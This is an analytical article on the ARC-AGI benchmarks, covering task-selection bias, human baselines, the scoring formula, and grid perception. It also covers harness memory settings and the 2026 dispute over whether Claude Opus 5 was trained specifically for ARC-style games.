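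According to the paper, "AI reasoning capability is tied to LRM [large reasoning model] knowledge". The claim is about how much fluid intelligence reasoning models have, since the foundation accepts that they have some.

Vahdati and colleagues went further and took the falling scores from one version to the next as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", meaning the ability to combine known rules in new ways. They report that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but their own figures for the best models show smaller drops, from 93.0% to 68.8% for Opus 4.6 and from over 96% to 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. They also say that leading models narrowed the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, but Gemini's cost per task less than doubled, from $7.17 to $13.62.

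The foundation's argument depends mostly on step 5, the claim that one explanation of the failures is better than all the others. Most of the objections below offer a different explanation or dispute how large the failures were.

### Tasks chosen because models fail

Designers who look for tasks that people can do and models can't are bound to find a gap between the two. The foundation is open about doing this. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, its president, Greg Kamradt, said that other benchmarks test superhuman or specialised skills and that ARC-AGI "takes the opposite design choice" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

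Choosing test puzzles because people solve them and models fail them can produce misleading scores. Suppose a person and a model each solve half of 1,000 puzzles, and their successes are statistically independent. The person would solve about 250 puzzles that the model fails. On a test made of only those puzzles, the person would score 100% and the model 0%, although they did equally well on the full set. A test made of the 250 or so puzzles that only the model solved would give the opposite result.

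The foundation aimed new ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the weaknesses of reasoning models, but its published rules for keeping a task or game refer only to human results and to simple methods such as brute-force search and random play. They do not require that a leading model failed it. Still, the foundation selected tasks that people could solve, and no rule prevented it from dropping tasks that models found easy.

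How much this matters depends on whether the claim is that a gap existed, that it was large, or that it would last.

Even if the test was built around model weaknesses, the gap between people and models existed, because designers can only find tasks that people solve and models fail if there are such tasks. Bad luck does not plausibly explain the gap either, because models from several companies failed nearly all of the hidden tasks. If the failures had been random, some of those models would have done much better than others.

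An ARC-AGI score alone does not measure how far a model is behind people at solving new problems in general. In spring 2025, o3 (medium) scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored about 60% on each. o3 was therefore about 7 or about 57 points behind people, depending on which puzzles the foundation had chosen.

The scores gave even less support to the claim that the gap would last. The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. A test aimed at the known weaknesses of current models may become outdated especially quickly, because companies can see the same weaknesses and work on them.

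### Solvable by some people

Step 2 of the argument is that ordinary people solve the tasks. In the human studies, however, the average person failed many of them, and only the panel as a whole reached 100%. Comparing a model with the panel instead of the average person can change the apparent gap a lot. Vahdati and colleagues list human performance as 100% on all three tests and put GPT-5.2 Pro, at 54.2%, about 46 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. They also mention that the average person scored 60%, which was only about 6 points above the model.

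*momom2's shortform*, on LessWrong, calls the ARC-AGI-3 launch claim that people score 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking". P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. The accusation goes too far, since the foundation published its selection rule and scoring formula. But the two numbers measure different things, because only the AI score depends on how many actions the model takes.

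Nobody has published an average human score for ARC-AGI-3 on the scale used for models, but ARC Prize gives enough data to work out an upper limit for part of the public set. Five public games had exactly ten recorded players each, and the number of levels each player finished is known:

| Game | Levels | Players who finished the game | Average share of levels finished | Highest possible average score |
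|---|---|---|---|---|
| ar25 | 8 | 5 of 10 | 80% | 74% |
| ft09 | 6 | 4 of 10 | 53% | 46% |
| ka59 | 7 | 3 of 10 | 49% | 44% |
| r11l | 6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| vc33 | 7 | 6 of 10 | 76% | 71% |
| All five | 34 | 28 of 50 | 72% | 67% |

The last column gives upper limits, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished. The real average must be lower than 67%, because many people who finished a level needed more actions than the baseline. These five games were also easier than the public set as a whole, with 56% of attempts succeeding compared with 42% across the full set. The claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that "humans reliably score >90%" is therefore wrong for typical players.

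The foundation reasonably replies that people are "our only proof point of general intelligence". If two untrained people finish a game, that proves the game requires no special training, though not that most people would find it easy. Even if the average person scored only 40 or 50%, the models of spring 2026 were far behind.

Because people also fail games, a model's failure on one game is limited evidence that it lacks fluid intelligence. Ten of the twelve people who tried sp80 did not finish it, which doesn't show that they lack fluid intelligence. They may have been tired or bored, or started with a wrong idea and run out of patience. The evidence against the models was stronger because they failed in almost every game.

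Another worry is that some tasks have more than one good answer. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that even an ideal solver would average 50% or less on tasks with two or three equally valid solutions. That estimate overlooks the second attempt. A solver who sees two valid answers can submit both, and one who sees three has a two-thirds chance of including the expected one. The paper also predicted that no system would ever score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, so hopelessly ambiguous tasks must be rare, unless models have learned from practice which answers the designers tend to prefer.

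### The score without squaring

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score measures completion and efficiency. Critics objected that the way the formula scores efficiency obscures how much a model completed. The table below recalculates some results in two other ways. One keeps the level weights but does not square the ratio of human to model actions, and the other counts the completed levels.

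| Result | Official formula | Without squaring | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 on ka59 | 2.04% | 2.7% | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Opus 4.7 on ar25 | 0.15% | 0.65% | 13% (1 of 8) |
| Opus 4.6 with Symbolica's harness, public games | 36.08% | — | 62% (113 of 182) |
| Invented: all five levels, at twice the human baseline | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Invented: first of six levels, at three times the baseline | 0.5% | 1.6% | 17% |

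The unsquared figures for Opus 4.7 are calculated backwards from its game scores. On ka59, the first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, so a game score of 2.04% means the level score was about 57%. The square root of that is 0.76, and the model took 37 actions, so the human baseline must have been about 28.

Squaring, the rule that critics attacked most, made little difference to the score on ka59. The level weights mattered more, since the same play would have earned about 8% even with squaring if all seven levels had counted equally. On ar25, where Opus used more than four times as many actions as the baseline, either dropping the squaring or weighting the levels equally would have raised the score to roughly 0.7%.

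A score near zero can therefore correspond to very different numbers of completed levels. If all 55 semi-private games have six levels, Opus 4.6 could have earned its 0.50% by completing three levels of a single game with as many actions as a human, which is about 1% of all levels. It could also have earned that score by completing the first two levels of most games with nearly five times as many actions as a human, which is about 30% of all levels. The true share was probably much closer to 1%, since its successor, Opus 4.7, finished no levels in some public games. But even 30% is well below the 72% that people averaged on the five games above.

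The limit of five times the human action count complicates this comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the limit's effect on scores negligible, which is right for the official formula because a level finished at six times the baseline would earn less than 3%. The limit could have a larger effect on a count of completed levels, because it stops slow models before they can finish.

momom2 also argues that the formula comes close to asking only whether a model matches the best human. That is an exaggeration. The baseline is the typical successful player, and a model that needs 10% more actions than that player still gets 83% for the level. With 50% more actions it gets 44%. The criticism is right about the top of the scale, though, because a model that plays every game far better than people do gets 100% and no more.

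The scoring rules exaggerated the gap but did not produce it, since it remains on any of these measures.

### Numbers and pictures

People find ARC puzzles much harder to solve as lists of numbers, which is how models receive them, than as pictures. Models may therefore reason well enough to solve the puzzles but fail because they misread the grids.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this with three sets of visual puzzles related to ARC. They first had a model describe each picture separately, so that it could not compare pictures and discover the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzles using both the pictures and the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%. On the other two sets, scores rose by 11 and 12.5 points.

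The most striking result came from ACRE, a set where the solver must infer which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22% alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions of the images. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA did the reasoning, the score was 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored by itself. The weaker model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had another model's descriptions.

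The authors also read the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to misperception. That share probably overstates how much misperception held the models back, because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake. A model that misread a picture and would also have missed the rule was counted only as having misread the picture. Better descriptions exposed some of these later mistakes. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o still failed 37 with the descriptions, and its failures to find the rule rose from four to nine. Writing a description also lets a base model do more work before it answers, which could explain part of the gain.

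Their experiments used pictures, whereas ARC Prize sends models numbers, which the models of 2025 handled much better. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave o3 the same simple puzzles in both forms. It solved 77% as numbers and 6% as pictures, or 29% when it could analyse the pictures with Python code. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell from 60% or more to about 5%. The models often got even the grid size wrong when working from pictures. So pictures would not have given these models the advantage that people get from seeing the puzzle.

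*DiG-bench* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on ARC-AGI-3. It rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of text instead of the 64-by-64 grid, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. Its preview version had scored 0.40% on the hidden games. On the text versions, people also lost the efficiency advantage they had on the originals.

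This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the foundation's argument. A model that could not explore an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and plan a solution should have failed the text versions too. But the text games were not exact copies. Some of the original logic is inherently spatial, according to the paper, so converting the games to text may have removed part of the reasoning along with the large grid. A short string also takes up far less of the model's context window, which makes the history of a game easier to track.

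The foundation argues that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 played tr87 well in the normal number format once it had Duke's harness. But that harness let the model search and compare screens with Python code, so the result does not show that the model could perceive the screen unaided as easily as a person can.

The foundation could also accept the *DiG-bench* result and argue that it supports its own position. Language models know text best, so a model that does well with text and badly with grids fits the claim that its reasoning depends on familiar subjects. By the foundation's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill a person can, including spatial ones, so a perceptual weakness that explained the gap would still count against the model. But the foundation could no longer say that the low score measures reasoning alone, which it designed the games to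 test.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

A high score can also be misleading. In the same study of simple puzzles, Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, tested whether models that got the right answer had found the intended rule. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. Each model had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

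In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. A person wrote this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Those numbers are arbitrary labels that a person looking at the picture would never see. Gemini's rule happened to fit all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

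In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 found the values that appeared least often, put them in numerical order and chose the second smallest. That rule gave the right answer, so it would have counted as a success on an ordinary test.

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. Models tended to write about cells, rows and values, while people wrote about shapes and objects. A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, but the rule matched the model's output grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

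The difference between people and models is less certain than these percentages suggest. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear for the researchers to classify. In the setting where the researchers compared rules, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, with at most about 55% of the puzzles solved using the intended rule. People solved 73%. If the unclassified rules were like the others, people solved about 67% of the puzzles with the intended rule. If none of them were as intended, people solved about 54% that way, level with o3. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts when working from numbers.

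The examples in a puzzle often fit several rules, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Unintended rules matter here because step 1 assumes that the puzzles test reasoning with core knowledge, and a rule about the numerical order of colour codes has nothing to do with objects or space. ARC-AGI-2 may have fewer unintended rules that fit the examples, because its intended rules are longer and more complex. But the team reports preliminary signs that models are overfitted to the standard number codes on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The team has not tested the models that later scored above 90%.

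The study also found that judging models by the final grid alone gave them too little credit when they worked from pictures. When o3 received pictures and could use Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. When these models worked from numbers instead, judging by the final grid gave them too much credit.

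The paper *ARC-AGI-3* defends the tests by citing their record. It says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models, and that ARC-AGI-2 scores rose in the same period that coding agents became commercially useful. This suggests that ARC scores track something that matters outside the puzzles. It doesn't show that they track fluid intelligence, because better training in fields where answers can be checked would also have improved both coding and puzzle-solving.

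### The goalpost dispute

Some commentators believe that AGI arrived with o3 and that people who have demanded more since then are moving the goalposts. On this view, the foundation does the same with its new versions of ARC-AGI, finding something else models can't do whenever they catch up.

The foundation replies that the series is meant to target what models still can't do. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target", so the test has to change as models improve.

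Chollet's record supports this reply. Since December 2024, before either of the newer tests came out, he has held that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for humans but hard for machines.

However, ARC Prize does treat a low score as proof that AGI is absent, while it responds to a high score with another test. When it released the human data for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, by Yarrow Bouchard, interprets the scores in the same one-sided way.

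A one-sided test can be logically sound. A reader who commented on *OpenAI GPT-5.6* compares it to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. A low score refutes the claim that a model has human-level intelligence, but a perfect score would not prove it. Chollet makes a similar argument, according to The Decoder. He says anyone who thinks AGI is possible should expect a true AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 eventually, because normal people can. The alternative, he says, is to believe that AI will always be an automation tool that needs human help with each new task.

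Both arguments assume that anything with human-level intelligence would pass. Most human attempts at the public games failed, so failing would count for much against a model only if the pass mark were well below 100%. Chollet's two options also leave out a third, that models will need less and less help as companies build memory and tools into them. Such a model could be quite general and still do badly on a test that provides neither memory nor tools.

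His standard for AGI is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can prove that there are no more tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* accepts the standard, saying that there is no AGI until every version of ARC-AGI is saturated and that we may have to wait even then, but it also asks how many more versions there can be. Without an answer, we can use the standard to rule out AGI but not to fully confirm it.

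A more useful measure may be how hard it becomes to find such tasks and how long models keep failing them. ARC-AGI-1 had been out for just over five years when o3-preview scored 87.5% on it, whereas Gemini 3 Deep Think reached a similar score on ARC-AGI-2 eleven months after that test's release. Models would reach high scores sooner if they were getting better at unfamiliar problems, but also if companies had started to train for each new test as soon as it appeared.

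## Memory settings and suspected targeted training in July 2026

Two models broke the ARC-AGI-3 record in July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the semi-private games, about five times the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 had scored in June. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Within days, OpenAI argued that the official harness had made its model look worse than it was. Others suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games of this kind, which would inflate its score.

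### How the two models played

Sol was the first verified commercial model to finish a whole game. According to ARC Prize's notes, quoted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, it almost always identified a game's main mechanics, which the models tested in spring had often failed to do. In lp85, for example, it learned to move one tile out of the way so that moving another would not disturb the first. It failed later, when a game needed a longer chain of inferences and it couldn't "compose what it's learned into a working plan".

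Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, bringing the total to six of 25. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model played four of the five at least as efficiently as people. ARC Prize attributed the record to stronger logical reasoning.

Opus 5 also translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. In June, ARC Prize had noted that Opus 4.8 recognised mirror reflections about column 31 in the game ar25. An equation makes such an observation easier to use. With a mirror line at column 31, an object in column x is reflected in column 62 − x, so a player who wants the reflection in column 40 must put the object in column 22. A model that calculates this in its reasoning can move the object straight there.

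ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the foundation had time to test the model only at its High reasoning setting, not at Max. The run cost $20,700, compared with $25,100 for Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol.

### What the official harness left out

On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation for Sol's failures. The company's researchers had examined some of Sol's games and found that it reasoned at length before each action but made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

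One was the treatment of hidden reasoning. Sol produces a private chain of thought before each action, and the harness discarded it once Sol had acted. On the next turn, Sol had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. For example, Sol might reason that one key turns a container, that a pattern in the corner is probably the target, and that it should test the paint next. If it left any of this out of its note, it had to work that part out again from the screens.

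The other was a limit on the history: the harness deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 complete screens would fit, and fewer if actions set off animations. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33 alone. In a long game, Sol would therefore lose the record of its early experiments as well as the reasoning behind them.

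OpenAI rebuilt the harness using its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers. The new version kept Sol's reasoning from one turn to the next. The researchers then stopped deleting old messages and instead used compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary the model can continue from. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and trains its models to work with them.

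| Part of the record | Official harness in July 2026 | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept between turns |
| Past moves and notes | Kept until the history is too long | Kept until the history is too long |
| Oldest history | Deleted | Condensed into a summary |
| Limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |

The different units in the last row matter little, because most of the text is game screens, which OpenAI's models process at about one token per character.

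On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With OpenAI's harness, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Sol thought less before each action, so more thinking cannot explain the improvement. According to OpenAI, Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every turn, and it followed more coherent strategies.

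OpenAI reports one score for both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The company also ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. Still, it compared the same model on the same 25 games, and the score nearly tripled, which is too large a change to explain by luck.

The result casts doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis that Sol's reasoning broke down when plans became more complex. A model that forgets most of its plan after every move would fail in much the same way. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, written before the experiment, suggested that reaching 50% would depend more on memory and supporting software than on greater intelligence.

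Sol's 38.3% can't be ranked against Opus 5's 30.16%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the two side by side. Opus 5's score comes from the hidden games, run in ARC Prize's harness. The choice of games alone can make a large difference. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the hidden ones, though ARC Prize now tells developers to expect the reverse.

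OpenAI also estimated from the official game logs that human testers averaged 48% on the public games, a figure ARC Prize had not published. With its memory settings on, Sol therefore scored about ten points below the average tester.

### Chollet's reply

ARC Prize first defended its harness by saying that official scores use a standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reports that Chollet then ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all customers can use. The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

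Letting a model keep its own reasoning is consistent with the foundation's original aim of keeping developers' intelligence out of the scores. Advice on how to explore a game would add some of that intelligence, but a model's earlier reasoning gives it no new information about the game. ARC Prize's testing policy also aims to give people and models the same procedure. Since people in the human study remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, there was a good case for letting models remember too.

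The line is harder to apply to general software adapted for the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 on the public games with an agent toolkit that developers also use for other work. But the published code includes ARC-AGI-3's action commands and a routine for storing its boards, so it contains information about the format.

Chollet also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different settings, but he considered this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. Test conditions may have been unequal even before OpenAI's experiment. According to The Decoder, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of the gap between 7.78% and 30.16% came from the interfaces,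 but The Decoder does not resolve the dispute.

### The two official harnesses

Chollet said that ARC Prize had repeatedly discussed with OpenAI how best to test its models, especially with compaction. In September, ARC Prize settled on two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how they differ.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes forward, but it must choose what to write in them. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, because the harness provides all the information needed. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can identify what it will need to remember.

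The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a company designed for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, as OpenAI did in July. This tests a model in conditions closer to those its customers use. However, ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the model carries forward, and one company's features may be better than another's.

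ARC Prize now labels results by harness and treats those from the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. GPT-6 Astra, the first model it reported under two harnesses, scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

### The suspicion about Opus 5

Opus 5's score of 30.16% came less than two months after Opus 4.8's 1.5%. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 5 for this kind of game. The company could have paid people to label useful actions, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles. It could then have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make the model better at exploring and discovering rules. Such genre-specific training would not require seeing any of the hidden games.

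The Decoder offers no direct evidence that Anthropic did this. It reports that Anthropic had not explained the gain, and says that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the developers of Opus 4.8 could also have seen the format, though they had less time to use it. ARC Prize published three preview games in July 2025 and the full public set of 25, including those three, in March 2026.

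The improvement may also have been less sudden than the two scores suggest. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%, but ARC Prize's results page lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's terms would have let the company retain the hidden tasks. If the 20% is about right, Anthropic had made most of the progress before Opus 5. OpenAI's scores had also risen 18-fold in about three months, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.78% for Sol.

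The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, but practice could still teach a model general habits, such as trying each key once, looking for a move counter and comparing screens. ARC Prize's policy lets it remove the scores of a company that targets its evaluation sets, but training on other games in the same style does not clearly violate that policy.

### The Witness benchmark

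Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, had a private set of puzzle games that could help test the suspicion. If Opus 5 had become better at unfamiliar games in general, it should also have improved on his. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version they released in September.

Each puzzle asks the player to draw a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths are valid. In an invented example, the path must separate black squares from white ones. If a player leaves both colours on the same side, the puzzle rejects the path and highlights the offending squares, which the player can use to guess the rule. The name comes from the 2016 video game *The Witness*, which has puzzles of this kind.

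The test set has 17 private games of 20 levels each. The first five levels of each game introduce the rule on small grids, and the others mostly test whether the player can plan with it on larger ones. Ning and colleagues generated the rules with an automated pipeline and discarded 97% of the candidate levels, mainly because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. They score models with ARC-AGI-3's formula, but the human baseline comes from members of their own team who had not seen the rules. A run ends when the model fails to solve a level within 300 actions.

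In July, before this version came out, Ning reported a score of 43.4 for Opus 5, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern was consistent with genre-specific training, but that he could not tell from his test what data Anthropic had used.

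Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that the first puzzle might not test novelty, and that a weaker result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, even though Opus 4.8's total score was much lower. He wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

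The September results give a fuller comparison. Each Witness score is an average over five runs of all 17 games:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 1.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Witness, full harness, first five levels | 22.8 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| Witness, full harness, all 20 levels | 1.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Witness, raw grid, first five levels | 11.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
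| Witness, minimal harness, first five levels | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |

Ning and colleagues' main score, which covers the first five levels, rose by 7.8 points. This gain supports the suspicion, but it leaves out much of the improvement. Opus 5 finished 405 of 1,700 levels, twice as many as Opus 4.8, and its score over all 20 levels was about five times as high. Many of the extra levels came after the introductory levels, when planning matters more than discovering the rule.

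The raw-grid result is more informative. The full harness shows the board as a text diagram with a legend, so the model doesn't have to identify the objects itself. When the researchers replaced the diagram with the 64-by-64 grid, Opus 4.8 lost about half its score and Opus 5 lost almost nothing. Opus 5 was evidently much better at reading such grids, which would raise its ARC-AGI-3 score a lot but add little on Witness, where the full harness already identifies the objects.

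Training on ARC-style games would produce this kind of improvement, especially since Witness runs on ARC-AGI-3's software and uses the same screen size. A general improvement in spatial reasoning would also produce it.

Opus 5 gained only 8 points with the minimal harness, which is the closest match to ARC Prize's setup. Scores so close to zero are hard to compare across different games, but the result does not rule out targeted training. The results also support OpenAI's complaint about memory. Given the same raw grid, Opus 5 scored 30.3 with the full harness's memory and other support, and 11.3 without them. However, the full harness also gives detailed advice on how to explore and test hypotheses, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

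The comparison between the two Anthropic models was also uneven, because Ning and colleagues gave Opus 5 a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call but ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The table therefore probably understates the gain, by an unknown amount. Every game in Witness involves drawing a path, so it covers a much narrower range of problems than ARC-AGI-3.

A large difference between the two benchmarks also appears outside Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6 on the first five levels of Witness, slightly below Opus 5, although it did far better on ARC-AGI-3. Either several companies had prepared their models for ARC-style games, or some of Witness's rules are harder to discover.

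On eight public games, Opus 5 could apply almost any rule it knew, but it had trouble discovering some of the rules. When the researchers gave it a written statement of the rules, its score on the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8, while general advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. Four of the eight games combine rules from *The Witness* that the model may have seen in training, so the test probably understates how hard it is to discover new rules.

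### What practice on similar games can do

Ning and colleagues also tested, on a small scale, what genre-specific training can achieve. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, on 22 path-drawing games whose rules did not appear in the private set. The model played each game eight times per round for 30 rounds. It received a reward for each level it solved and a small penalty for each call, but no reward for explaining a rule correctly.

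On the private games, its score for the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. Some of what it learned carried over to new rules in the same genre. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests, which included breaking ciphers and discovering physical laws. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did not improve under the same training.

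The training seems to have improved the model's ability to use rules more than its ability to find them. On the eight public games, an early version of the trained model scored 15.9 without the rules and 47.7 with them. The untrained model scored 8.0 without them and 10.1 with them.

A company with far more computing power and games could presumably gain much more, so the suspected training of Opus 5 is feasible. But some of the skill transferred in the same experiment, which suggests that a score gained through such training can reflect some real ability. Ning expects the field to develop as coding did. In coding, companies first trained for the best-known benchmarks, and models learned to handle a wider range of work as researchers added harder and more varied benchmarks.

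## Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores from September 2026

Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 record of 30.16% lasted about six weeks. In early September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. By mid-November, Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%, although most other companies' models still scored below 11%. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had put saturation at the end of the year if the trend continued, but GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% less than two months later.

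### Astra's scores and costs

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, both on the Standard harness, where it kept only its own notes, and on the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
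| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Astra's 99.9% score almost certainly means that it finished every level of all 55 games. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, so an unfinished game always lacks its last level, which carries the most weight. In a ten-level game, the last level is worth 18% of the game score, so missing it would lower the total score by about 0.3 points. Missing the last level of a shorter game would lower it more. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, since a few unfinished levels in two or three games could produce them.

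On the Standard harness, effort mattered much more, but scores did not rise steadily with it. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort, and the 18-point gap is probably too large to be chance. One possible cause is that with reasoning off, the model has to do all its work in the visible reply, where it can become part of the notes. At low effort, it does some of the work in private reasoning, which the harness then discards.

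Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness even with no reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The result also helps separate the effects of the adapter's two features, which OpenAI had tested only together in July. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from the fuller record of the game.

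Astra was also faster with the adapter. In ARC Prize's comparison of the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved on both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast overall. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, Astra would have solved only about a third of the 480 combinations on the Standard harness.

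More reasoning generally made a run cheaper, probably because a model that works out a game sooner takes fewer actions, and each action requires another call to the model. Low effort on the Standard harness was an exception, possibly because Astra got stuck on early levels and quickly reached the action limit, which would have ended the game before it became expensive.

The best run cost about $342 per game. Participants in the human study earned $115 per session and tried about nine games. At the 42% success rate on the public games, and including the $5 bonus per finished game, that comes to about $35 per finished game, a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimates that electricity equal to the energy a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure is hard to compare with Astra's cost because OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity.

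### Fewer actions than people needed

In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If a typical successful player needed 30 actions on a level, Astra would need about 14 or 15. Most of that saving has no effect on its score because level scores are capped.

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now says that efficiency still separates people from brute-force programs, but that leading models show a more "binary-like pattern", in which they usually play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand how it works.

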